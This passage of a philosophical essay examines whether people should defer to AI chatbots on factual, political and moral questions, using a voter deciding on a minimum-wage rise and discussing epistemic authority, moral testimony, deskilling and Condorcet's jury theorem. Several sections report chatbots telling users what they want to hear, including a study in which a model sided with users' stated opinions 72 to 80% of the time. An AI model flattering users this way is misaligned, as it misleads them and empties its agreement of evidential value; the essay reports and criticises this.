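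Agreement among experts can also mislead a layperson. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. A second opinion is extra evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when he is wrong. Economists partly meet this condition, since they check one another's work. Two chatbots may not, because developers train them on much of the same text, and both can pick up the same mistake from it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in every case, though he accepts that simply counting experts is often a bad idea.

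A chatbot has test scores instead of credentials. A high score on an economics exam is some reason to trust it on economics, as a degree would be, but no exam covers whether the wage should rise. Interests are harder to judge. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The voter can look up who pays the restaurant owners' economist. A chatbot earns no fees itself, but its owner does, and she can't easily find out whether the owner's interests have influenced an answer.

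Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. A layperson can't check most expert claims when they are made, but some become easy to check later. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right town on the right day can see whether it happens. An expert who is repeatedly right about claims laypeople can check has earned some trust on those they can't. A chatbot's track record is easier to check than a human expert's, because researchers can ask it thousands of questions with known answers, whereas few voters could find out how often a particular economist has been right.

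### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose the voter has found a source more reliable than she is. She still has to decide what to do with her own reasons. On the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski adapted from Joseph Raz's work on authority, the source's judgment replaces them. On the total evidence view, the source's judgment is one more reason, perhaps a very weighty one, to consider along with the others.

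Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority* that the main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose the voter is right on about 70% of yes-or-no questions of some kind, the source is right on about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the source will be right on about 27 of those. She will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the source, and probably less often if she sometimes goes with her own judgment instead.

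The two views often give similar answers. Suppose a friend makes a factual claim about the last minimum-wage rise, and the voter's own evidence makes it 60% likely. An AI that is right about 90% of such claims labels it false. If she preempts, she ignores her own evidence and gives the claim a 10% chance of being true. If she weighs the AI's verdict together with her own evidence, she starts with odds of 60 to 40 in the claim's favour. The AI would label a true claim false 10% of the time and a false claim false 90% of the time, so its verdict divides those odds by nine, to 60 to 360, or about a 14% chance.

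The gap grows when her own evidence is stronger or the AI is less reliable:

| Chance of truth on her own evidence | Accuracy of the AI, which says "false" | Chance of truth if she preempts | Chance of truth if she weighs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 10% | 14% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 31% |
| 95% | 90% | 10% | 68% |
| 60% | 70% | 30% | 39% |
| 60% | 99% | 1% | 1.5% |

If an AI that is right 90% of the time disagrees with her, she should keep believing the claim only if her own evidence made it more than 90% likely. Someone who weighs everything will therefore still side with a very reliable source nearly every time. The views also differ slightly when the AI agrees with her. In the original example, if the AI had called the claim true, she should be 90% confident in it under preemption and 93% confident if she weighs everything. Jäger reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy,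 that a person's own good reason adds support even to an expert's word.

These figures assume that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the voter's evidence. If the AI had already taken her evidence into account, adding it again would count it twice, and 10% could be the right answer after all. Grundmann builds a strong case for preemption on this point in *Preemptive Authority*. An expert has usually considered everything a layperson knows about the subject and weighed it better, so a layperson who adjusts the expert's conclusion will probably make it worse.

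Grundmann's argument applies only when a layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on reasons from outside the field, or that rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Einstein's judgments about physics typically meet these conditions, but a verdict on whether to raise the minimum wage does not, because it depends partly on values, which lie outside economics, and because informed people with the same evidence still disagree. A voter may also know things about her town that the AI doesn't. So Grundmann's argument gives her no reason to let a chatbot's verdict replace her own reasons on a contested question.

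A voter who relies on a chatbot can at least ask whether it has considered her reasons. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński about his time as a trainee pilot. His instructor rejected the route he had carefully calculated, told him to take another, and flew off without explaining why. Bocheński couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. The voter can type hers in and see whether the answer changes. But if the chatbot changes its answer only to please her, she learns nothing from the change.

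### Noticing when the AI is wrong

Another drawback of preemption is that a person who sets her own reasons aside can't use them to notice that a source is failing. Grundmann accepts this. In his view, preempted reasons have no weight, so she can't use them against an expert even when the expert says something that strikes her as absurd. She can object only on grounds from outside the field, such as a logical mistake.

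Someone who weighs all the evidence can also use what she knows to judge how reliable an AI is. Suppose the voter knows the local restaurant trade well. She thinks there is an 80% chance that her chatbot correctly judges 90% of claims about it, and a 20% chance that it does no better than a coin toss. The chatbot now rejects a claim that her own evidence makes 95% likely. A reliable chatbot would reject such a claim only about 14% of the time, while an unreliable one would reject it half the time. She should therefore lower her confidence that the chatbot is reliable from 80% to about 53%. After three such disagreements on separate claims, her confidence should be about 8%. If her own evidence had made each claim only 60% likely, she should still be about 70% confident after three disagreements.

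Weaker reasoning would therefore be a problem even for someone who cared only about true beliefs. If she can't gather good evidence of her own, she gets almost no warning when her source goes wrong. But the calculation assumes that her 95% is justified, and people who overrate their own judgment will blame a good source for their own mistakes.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI and argues that some systems may count as artificial epistemic authorities, because they are much more reliable than their users in some field and can help them there. But he rejects preemption, and he thinks the usual objections to it apply more strongly to AI than to human experts. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered everything they know. AI can also influence what they read and believe, which makes it harder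 for them to find out that it has misled them. And if the system gives no reasons, a user who sets aside her own reasons has only its answer to rely on.

Lange recommends deferring to an artificial authority by default, but withholding or reconsidering if any of these conditions holds:

- The question is outside the field for which the AI has a validated record.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
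- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI has plausibly not considered.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, although deferring by default is closer to preemption than the weighing in the table is. The difference hardly matters for the voter. Nobody has validated an AI on whether the minimum wage should rise, and well-qualified economists disagree about it, so Lange's rule tells her not to defer. He thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, though some medical imaging tools come close.

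Lange also expects his approach to protect people's skills, because it requires them to stay alert to these conditions, but he has no data on whether they would. Shaw and Nave's participants usually adopted the chatbot's wrong answers, even on short puzzles they could have checked.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that an AI cannot be an expert, however accurate, because expertise takes understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. But a person who makes an AI's abilities her own can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and this agent can be an expert. A radiologist who knows when to overrule an imaging tool might qualify. The voter who reads one sentence and votes would not, because on this account neither the voter nor the AI has the understanding that expertise takes.

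Defenders of AI can reply that a patient wants a correct diagnosis, whether or not its source understands medicine. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) takes a position in between, concluding that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, but that people aren't justified in believing something merely because it came from a model.

Much of this dispute is about what the words "expert" and "testimony" should cover. To avoid it, Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends treating an AI as if it were a human giving testimony in order to answer a particular question about it, while keeping track of how it differs from one. The useful question is then which of those differences affect whether, and how much, people should rely on the AI.

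### Six proposed differences

Writers on the subject have suggested several ways that relying on an AI might differ from relying on a human expert, and six of them seem important enough to test.

| Proposed difference | Do human experts share it? | Is it a matter of degree? | Would better AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accountable speaker | Rarely | No | No |
| Hidden reasoning | Largely | Yes | Perhaps |
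| No boundary of competence | Some commentators do | Yes | Partly |
| Adaptation to the user's wishes | Flatterers do | Yes | Only if developers aim for it |
| Constant availability at almost no cost | No, but newspapers come close | Yes | No, it would add to the appeal |
| A few systems advising everyone | Sometimes, through shared teachers | Yes | No |

Depending on an AI seems to differ in kind from depending on an expert only because an AI's verdict has no speaker who can take responsibility for it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, uses a common distinction between trusting people, who can betray us, and relying on things, which can only fail. She argues that scientists need to trust one another because they can't check all of one another's work, and that they can do so because each of them can take responsibility for what they did.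 They may also rely on an instrument they don't understand, provided that someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. With some AI systems, nobody can fully do this, because the computations are too fast and complex to follow.

Koskinen considers three responses. Scientists could settle for reliability, treat the AI as a kind of partial agent, or treat a scientist and an AI as a single extended agent for which the scientist takes responsibility. She argues that all three conflict with how most philosophers in her field explain trust in science.

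The voter's position is similar. An economist who gives her careless advice can lose his reputation, so he has a reason to take care. A company may lose customers if its chatbot is often wrong, but nobody there has considered her question or will vouch for the answer. A defender of relying on chatbots could reply that people rely on thermometers, which aren't responsible for anything, and that testing can show whether a chatbot is accurate even if there is nobody to blame. This is a good reply for factual questions, but it is weaker when no test of accuracy exists, because then the voter has neither a record of accuracy nor a responsible person to go on. Better models wouldn't change that, though laws could make companies answer for more of what their chatbots say.

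Hidden reasoning is less distinctive of AI. Most patients can't follow a radiologist's reasoning either, and Koskinen notes that researchers' thinking isn't fully transparent even to themselves. But another radiologist can check the first one's work, whereas nobody can fully trace how a large model reached its answer. This matters most when a system gives a result without reasons, such as a diagnosis from a scan. A chatbot can set out an argument, and the voter or an economist can check its premises without knowing how the model works. The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict, but that is true of people too. Researchers may also get better at tracing what happens inside a model.

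People can tell from a human expert's title where the expertise stops, so they know not to ask a cardiologist about tax. Some experts give opinions outside their field, but listeners can see that they are doing so. A chatbot answers in the same fluent style whether or not its answer is reliable. The tools that Churina and colleagues compared, for example, gave simple verdicts even on claims with mixed evidence. A better AI would have fewer weak areas and might admit to more of them, but greater accuracy alone wouldn't show a voter which parts of an answer are facts and which are value judgments.

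Some experts have long told clients what they want to hear, but a chatbot can do this for millions of people separately. It can encourage both a supporter and an opponent of the rise, and neither sees what it told the other. If the chatbot would agree with the voter whether she was right or wrong, it is like a follower of Goldman's guru, and its agreement is no evidence that she is right.

Suppose, less extremely, that it backs her view 90% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong. If she is 60% confident, its agreement should raise her confidence only to about 66%, while its disagreement should lower it to about 33%. She should therefore give more weight to an answer she dislikes than to one she likes. A more capable model may only be better at predicting what she wants to hear, so the remedy depends on what developers train it to do. Training it to earn users'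 approval could make the problem worse, as Sharma and colleagues' ratings data suggest.

The ease of asking an AI affects whether the voter keeps her reasoning skills more than whether she is justified in a particular belief. Hardwig says that he can choose where to think for himself. In the past, that choice depended largely on how difficult or expensive it was to consult an expert. Most people couldn't ring an economist about every ballot measure, so they worked out an opinion, borrowed one from a friend or newspaper, or went without. Newspapers were easy to consult too, but a reader couldn't ask one about her brother or her landlord. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues are right that this is a difference of degree, but it still affects how much practice people get, and a better AI would give them even less reason to hesitate before asking.

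People have also long shared their sources. Goldman observes that experts in the same field often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same few colleagues. When a few chatbots advise nearly everyone, the same thing happens on a larger scale. Two neighbours who get the same answer from the same chatbot may think they have confirmed it, even though both answers came from one source. They also lose disagreement as a warning sign, which Lange describes, because systems that share a mistake won't disagree about it. More accurate models would make such mistakes rarer, but would also give people less reason to look for them. Differently trained systems would help more.

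### What an AI's track record can support

Defenders of deference can point out that researchers can test an AI in ways no human expert would put up with. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing only the user's stated politics, to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, a voter has better evidence that the AI isn't tailoring its answers to her politics than she is ever likely to have about an economist. Lange adds that AI systems don't get tired and may have fewer conflicts of interest than people. And if a chatbot has a good record, it seems inconsistent to reject it because its reasoning is hidden when people accept the same from their doctors.

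This is persuasive for disputed facts. If a system has been right about 90% of claims like the friend's, the voter has better reason to believe it than to believe most commentators. But the record has to be for the model she is using, which companies often replace, and it has to cover similar questions. A high score on rumours that fact-checkers have already settled is weak evidence of accuracy on claims where the evidence conflicts.

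Part of the minimum-wage dispute could become checkable in Goldman's sense. A chatbot could predict how many restaurant jobs a state will have two years after a rise, and researchers could later compare its prediction with the official figures. A claim about how many jobs the rise eliminated would be harder to check, because nobody can observe the same state without the rise. Neither a chatbot nor a human expert can have a track record on whether higher pay justified those losses, so track records can't support deferring to anyone on that question.

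## Whether moral and political judgment should be deferred at all

Nobody has a track record on whether higher pay for many workers is worth other people losing their jobs, but the voter could still ask someone and believe the answer. Philosophers call this moral deference, or relying on moral testimony. Many think it is problematic in a way that believing a chemist about chemistry is not, even when the adviser is right. Others think it is often sensible and sometimes a duty.

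### Why it seems odder than believing a chemist

Someone can take a chemist's word that mixing bleach and ammonia gives off a poisonous gas without working out the reaction. The philosopher Alison Hills describes a moral case, in which Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people find Eleanor's reliance on her friend disturbing, whether or not the friend is right.

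Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. He assumes that moral questions have true answers and that some people know them, but he still thinks something is wrong with relying on the app. Sharma and colleagues found that some people used Claude in much this way.

Howell accepts some of what looks like moral deference. If the voter asks a chatbot how many jobs a wage rise would eliminate and then makes up her own mind, she defers only about facts, which he thinks is fine. She could also tell the chatbot how much she cares about low-paid workers and about small businesses, and ask which vote fits those values. Howell finds that somewhat troubling, and more so if she doesn't know which of her values the chatbot used. He is most troubled by someone who adopts a new value only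 because an adviser holds it. When a chatbot says only that the wage should rise, the voter can't tell which kind of deference agreeing would involve.

Howell doubts that the unreliability of moral advisers explains why moral deference seems odd, because deferring to oneself seems just as odd. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to call his wife Lanie should probably accept that this is her name. But if he learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt that belief on that basis, even though he has no special reason to distrust his former self. Disagreement about morality doesn't fully explain the oddity either. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet someone who had to take another person's word for it would worry us more than Eleanor does.

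*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation for our unease about moral deference, which is that deferring to an equal is suspicious on any subject. This would explain the unease if we regard most other adults as our equals in moral judgment. It would also mean that there is nothing odd about deferring to an AI if someone could show that it judges moral questions better than we do.

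### What a person who understands can do

Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that adults have strong reasons to think moral questions through for themselves. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. In a later survey of the debate, *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), Hills describes this understanding as a set of six abilities. Suppose a café owner keeps the tips that customers leave for the staff. Someone who understands why this is wrong can usually:

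1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that it is wrong when told only that the customers meant the money for the staff;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a charity that spends donations for flood victims on new offices;
5. give the right reason when told only that the owner acted wrongly;
6. give the right reason when told only that the charity acted wrongly.

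Someone who knows only that the owner acted wrongly can repeat the verdict but may have nothing to say about the charity. Hills thinks people develop these abilities through practice and usually can't get them by being told the answer. If so, a voter who gets correct moral verdicts from a chatbot could learn more moral truths without getting better at judging new cases.

Hills also thinks understanding affects how much credit people deserve for what they do. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right has acted rightly, but he didn't respond to the reasons that made it right. Hills treats acting from understanding as an ideal, but she doesn't forbid deference. In her analogy, a temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop after one shouldn't try to do the same. Similarly, she thinks some people judge so badly that they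 would do better to find a good adviser and obey.

Hills objects to accepting a moral claim without the reasons for it. Chatbots usually give reasons, so a voter who examines those reasons is taking advice, which Hills encourages. But if the voter accepts the verdict without weighing the reasons, she is in Eleanor's position.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues against Hills that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. On this view, someone who has lived on the minimum wage may understand something about it that they can't put into an argument, and that other people wouldn't get from a chatbot's reasons or from reading their essay.

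Howell thinks deference is a problem for a person's character. Someone who learns from an adviser that she ought to give to the needy may have no desire to give, and the belief may be unconnected to the rest of what she thinks. Hills replies that people can also be unmoved by moral beliefs they reached themselves, and that trusting a good adviser might be the first step towards caring.

### Two defences of moral deference

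Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that people take moral advice all the time. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They ask a friend because they have a stake in the answer and don't trust themselves to be impartial. If they kept thinking after hearing the friend's view, they might only argue themselves out of it. Sliwa also thinks some people are better at noticing unfairness or cruelty, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

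Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples of moral deference disturb us for reasons other than the deference itself. In one, a man watches a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his suit. We are disturbed that he needs to ask, but since he does, he is right to phone. In another, a woman with no self-confidence lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa thinks she has given up making decisions, and that it would be just as bad if he chose her clothes and meals.

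Sliwa argues that Eleanor goes wrong because thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about eating meat. A different friend, equally reliable in general, might have told her the opposite. Sliwa compares this to owning a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. The owner can't settle the matter by believing whichever expert he happens to ask. So even Sliwa's defence of moral testimony doesn't support a voter accepting an AI verdict on a contested question.

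In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so they must sometimes defer to a moral expert. This adds a moral duty to the track-record argument for preemption, since a voter who ignores a more reliable adviser runs a greater risk of wronging somebody. Thinking for oneself seems a poor excuse for taking that risk, especially when other people would be harmed.

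Enoch traces our unease about moral deference to the emotions that go with moral judgments. We want people to care about the particular things that make acts right or wrong, such as a child's safety, and not only about doing whatever is right. Someone who defers may care only about doing whatever is right. Enoch still argues for deferring, but his argument applies only if a voter has good reason to think her adviser is less likely than she is to be wrong.

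### Recognising a good moral adviser

Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), argues that good reasons to trust another person's moral judgment are hard to find, because there is no moral equivalent of an eye test. People have to answer difficult moral questions themselves to find out who answers them correctly. Sliwa replies that this problem applies equally to one's own judgment, so it gives people no reason to prefer their own view to a friend's. She adds that people also have to use their own mathematical reasoning to check someone else's, and nobody objects to trusting mathematicians.

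Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, explains when this problem arises. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. A "cognitive island" is a field with no test that outsiders can judge by and no link to another field that has one. On such an island, people need the skill themselves to recognise who else has it. Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely examples and macroeconomics a possible one, though he doesn't try to prove this for any of them.

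Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice is useless because beginners can't identify experts and experts don't need advice. Nguyen answers that most people are somewhere between beginner and expert. A man who is generally morally perceptive but often misjudges jokes about race can see that a friend has good judgment on other matters, and then trust that friend's opinion of a Halloween costume. A student can recognise that her tutor reasons better than she does because the tutor keeps producing arguments that change her mind.

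But these methods work only for people whose judgment is already fairly good. A racist will tend to choose advisers who are more racist, find their explanations illuminating, and become more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without laziness or bad faith. People with opposite views will also choose different experts, so experts can't settle those people's moral disputes.

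A voter who judges chatbots by whether their moral answers sound right is in this position, and a chatbot that adapts to her views makes it worse. Nguyen also observes that a good friend's silence is somewhat reassuring, since the friend would probably mention it if we were behaving badly. A chatbot usually has only the information its user chooses to give it, so its silence is much less reassuring.

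If moral judgment can't be checked against anything outside itself, someone whose moral judgment has faded would have to use that same faded judgment to notice the loss. The harm would therefore be hard to detect, but this doesn't show that it happens.

### Moral deskilling

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that technology could erode people's moral skills by taking away occasions to practise them. She holds that people need these skills to develop practical wisdom and good character. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. An officer whose weapons select their own targets, for instance, would get less practice at deciding when to hold fire. Vallor thinks technology could also improve people's moral skills, but she argues that market and cultural forces don't currently favour this.

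She presents this as a hypothesis and supports it with examples. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the writing on moral deskilling still consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. The one classroom study it describes in this area lacked full random assignment and found only a modest link. Experiments in which chatbots shifted people's moral judgments measured opinions rather than skill, so they don't show whether moral skill declines. The claim that moral skills fade without practice therefore rests mainly on an analogy with other skills, some of which, such as hand-flying an airliner, have held up quite well. Hills's list suggests a direct test, in which researchers could ask people who had spent months getting moral verdicts from a chatbot to judge and explain new cases without it.

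People may also lose some moral skills and keep others. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the worry that decision-makers will always hand over the same task first, because doing so frees the most attention for harder decisions. That is often a good reason to hand it over, and the paper identifies no sure way to prevent the resulting loss of skill. It suggests that people who regularly ask themselves which of their abilities are fading might gain in judgment what they lose in technical skill. Neither this suggestion nor Vallor's hypothesis has been properly tested.

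### Mill on keeping disagreement alive

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people need to hear opposing views even when the accepted view is correct. He thought silencing an opinion was harmful if the opinion was true or, like most competing opinions, partly true. But he also argued that even a wholly true belief becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth" if nobody challenges it. People keep repeating it after they have forgotten the grounds for it, and may eventually forget what it means. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where there is nothing to be said for the wrong answer. On morals and politics, he thought that defending a view consists mostly of answering the arguments for opposing views.

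Mill was writing about censorship and social pressure, but the result he feared could follow without anyone being silenced if most people got the same answer from the same few systems and stopped arguing. He also insisted that people should hear opposing arguments from those who really believe them and will defend them as well as they can. A chatbot can present the other side's case, but it has no beliefs in the relevant sense, or at least no stake in a dispute such as the one over the minimum wage.

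Mill was less strict about this when agreement had become so wide that real opponents were hard to find. He thought teachers should then invent a substitute, and he admired how Socrates questioned people until they saw that they didn't understand their own opinions. A chatbot could question people this way well. Whether AI helps or harms live disagreement in Mill's sense therefore depends on whether people ask it to end their arguments or to continue them.

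### A hundred and one voters

Disagreement can also make a group more accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and they judge independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. On average about 61 of them will be right, and the number rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

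Now suppose all 101 follow an AI that is right 90% of the time. Each person is far more accurate than before, but the group is right only 90% of the time. Its mistakes are also unanimous, so it lacks the large minority that usually votes the other way, and can keep arguing, when independent voters get a question wrong.

The comparison depends heavily on how good the individuals are:

| Each person's chance of being right | Majority of 101 independent voters is right | Group is right if all follow the AI |
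|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 90% |
| 55% | 84% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 45% | 16% | 90% |

A majority vote among people who judge independently beats this AI only if each person is right more than about 56% of the time. If each person is right less than 50% of the time, the majority does worse than a single voter, because most of the group is likely to be wrong. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, showing that as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if individuals are right more than half the time and zero if they are right less than half the time.

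A group can lose much of its advantage before everyone defers. If 21 of the 101 people follow the AI and the other 80 still judge independently, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The 21 are each more accurate than before, but the group is less accurate because those 21 now all make the same mistakes. Once 51 people follow the AI, the majority always matches its verdict.

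These figures overstate how accurate a real majority would be, because voters already share many of their sources. A fair comparison would start well below 98%. An AI could also make the majority more accurate by giving people better evidence and leaving the judgment to them. Raising individual accuracy from 45% to 55% would raise the majority's accuracy from 16% to 84%, but only if people didn't all misread the same evidence in the same way.

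A more basic difficulty with contested questions is that the theorem assumes one of the two answers is right and everyone is trying to find it. That assumption may hold when the question is whether a rise would reduce employment. But informed people disagree about whether there is one right answer to how much a lost job matters compared with a pay rise, and if there is one, nobody can check how often voters find it. We can't tell whether voters are right 60% or 45% of the time, so we don't know whether the theorem favours the crowd or the AI. Many people also vote according to their own interests or values. If they all followed one source, the result would no longer show what they wanted, however wise the source was.

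### Optimisation and self-authorship

Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out a case for deferring to AI far more widely, and then rejects it. The title comes from a 2024 joke about schoolboys who constantly ask Claude what to do, which some people online then adopted in earnest. The case for deference begins with the "outside view", the practice of trusting broad patterns over one's own impressions, as insurers do when they set prices. Its supporters could then make four arguments:

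- People neglect scale. One identifiable victim moves them more than thousands of statistical ones, and they care too little about future generations.
- People are morally confused. Their intuitions evolved in small groups, and an AI could bring more knowledge to modern problems.
- People can't coordinate. Individual choices haven't solved problems such as climate change, which an AI could solve by steering everyone at once.
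- People don't satisfy their own preferences. They drink too much and choose the wrong partners, and an AI might leave them happier by their own account.

The arguments from scale and confusion are good reasons to doubt human judgment, but they support deference only if people can also tell that the AI's moral judgment is better. McGrath and Nguyen think nobody can publicly establish that. To coordinate, people need to follow a common rule, which they can make through treaties and laws without consulting a wise adviser or giving up their opinions. The argument from preferences is the easiest to test, since researchers can ask people whether they are more satisfied. But the Cosmos Institute points out that an AI might have shaped the desires it then satisfies.

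The institute's main reply is that people should direct their own lives, because they mature by choosing, struggling and learning from mistakes. Even perfect decisions would leave them undeveloped if someone else made them. It adds that some goods can't be measured on one scale, and that obligations to family and friends lose their character if an outside system decides how to meet them. Philosophers such as Adam Smith, Kant and Rawls also asked people to take an impartial view, but expected them to imagine that view themselves.

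This reply is persuasive about careers and marriages, where the person who chooses badly suffers much of the harm, but less so about voting. A café worker whose pay depends on the result may care more about whether voters choose well than about whether deciding helped them grow as people. The claim that people develop judgment by making mistakes is also partly empirical, and the essay offers no evidence for it.

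Self-authorship still matters in voting, because voters impose the result on one another. If the café worker loses his job after the rise, he can reasonably ask the voter why she supported it. If she simply took the chatbot's word, she can only repeat what it told her. To answer him properly, she has to understand the reasons for her view, even if she had help reaching it. With Hills's abilities, she can give him those reasons, listen to his objection and perhaps change her mind about the next rise.

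## Ways of using AI that keep people reasoning

The voter can give the café worker a proper answer only if she has reasons she can defend on her own. Philosophers call this ability epistemic agency, which means forming one's own judgments and being able to defend the reasons behind them. Researchers have proposed several ways of using AI that might protect it and have tested some of them.

### Agency and correct beliefs

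The philosopher Catherine Elgin has developed one of the main accounts of epistemic agency. Her *Epistemic Ecology* (2025) treats people as agents who build and correct their ways of finding things out. Larson, in *Responsibility to Reflect*, sums up Elgin's standard as a rule modelled on Kant, that people should reason only from beliefs and principles they could defend in a community of equals. He gives the example of Theodore, who believes that dogs can grow more than 20 feet tall because he has read a book about Clifford the Big Red Dog, but can't defend that reason when his friends ask about it.

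Someone can hold a true belief and still fail Elgin's test. Suppose two voters correctly believe that the last minimum-wage rise eliminated few restaurant jobs. One can describe the figures she relied on and explain why she trusts them. The other read a chatbot's one-line answer and can't say anything more. Only the first is exercising epistemic agency. Someone can also weigh the evidence carefully, defend her conclusion well and still be wrong, perhaps because the official figures contained a mistake.

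As New Books Network describes Elgin's view, thinking for oneself and depending on others support each other, because people rely on shared standards to correct themselves and help to improve those standards. On this view, the voter could take a figure from a chatbot if she could defend trusting it. Her neighbours might accept "the chatbot said so" as a defence for last year's unemployment rate, but they wouldn't accept it on whether the wage should rise, because they have no shared way of checking whether the chatbot is right about that.

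Larson also reports Elgin's point that people control when they stop gathering evidence, looking at other perspectives and checking their inferences. A chatbot can tempt the voter to stop after a few seconds. Most of the proposed remedies are meant to keep her inquiring for longer.

### Telling people how much they are offloading

People may not notice how much thinking they hand over to AI, especially when a fluent explanation makes them feel that they understand. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports a preregistered experiment from August 2026 designed to make them notice. The 704 participants in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones without help. All but the control group had an AI assistant during practice, which gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer.

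After each practice problem, some participants saw a short AI-written message about their use of the assistant. It described what they had asked for, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on the next problem, but didn't tell them to ask for less help. Other participants earned more points for a correct answer if they had relied on the assistant less: 10 if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

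| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with messages | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The two groups that saw messages asked for fewer full answers than the other two AI groups. They also scored five or six percentage points higher on the test, or roughly one extra correct answer for every three people. The points system had no detectable effect on either outcome. It led people to consult the assistant on fewer problems, but when they did, they still mostly asked for full answers.

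The evidence for the messages is promising but thin. The researchers used one-sided tests, as they had said they would, but both results would narrowly miss statistical significance on the more usual two-sided tests. People who saw the messages also did no better than people who had never had AI. The messages may have prevented a loss from using AI, but there may have been no loss, since the gap between the AI-only group and the group without AI could easily be chance. The test came straight after practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

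The messages seem to have worked by interrupting a habit. About 39% of people asked for at least one full answer, both with and without messages. But after getting one, people who saw no messages asked for the next answer too 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw them. Those who saw messages were no better at predicting their own test scores, so they may not have become better judges of their ability. They may instead have disliked reading that the assistant had done the work.

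A chatbot could send the voter a similar message, for example that she has asked for its conclusion on each of the last five ballot measures. Deciding when to send one would be harder, because software can easily recognise a full answer to a fraction problem, while a summary of the minimum-wage debate can partly convey a verdict through its choice of words.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

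People can also write down their own answer before they look at the AI's. That way they do some reasoning themselves, and if the AI's answer differs, they have a reason to look again. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three rules with 199 people, who had to answer first, wait for the AI's advice, or request it. Participants followed the AI's mistakes less often under these rules than when the advice appeared immediately with an explanation. But they rated the most effective rules lowest, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

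That experiment measured how well people used an AI's advice, not how well they reasoned after losing it. Later studies suggest that answering first isn't enough to build lasting skill. Rani and colleagues had people judge news items alone before discussing them with a chatbot, and over a month their unaided judgment didn't improve. Answering first doesn't always protect people from bad advice either. Jones and colleagues' participants also answered every question before talking to a chatbot, but when they got no feedback, the unreliable chatbot still persuaded them about half the time. Zhi and colleagues' essay writers also gained no clear advantage from starting without AI.

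Telling the chatbot one's answer also carries a risk. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how often GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated opinions. On three sets of questions, it sided with the user 72 to 80% of the time, whereas a neutral model would have done so about half the time. If a voter types in her provisional answer, the chatbot may therefore agree and give her better arguments for it. She would do better to write her answer on paper and not share it with the chatbot at first.

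### Asking questions instead of giving conclusions

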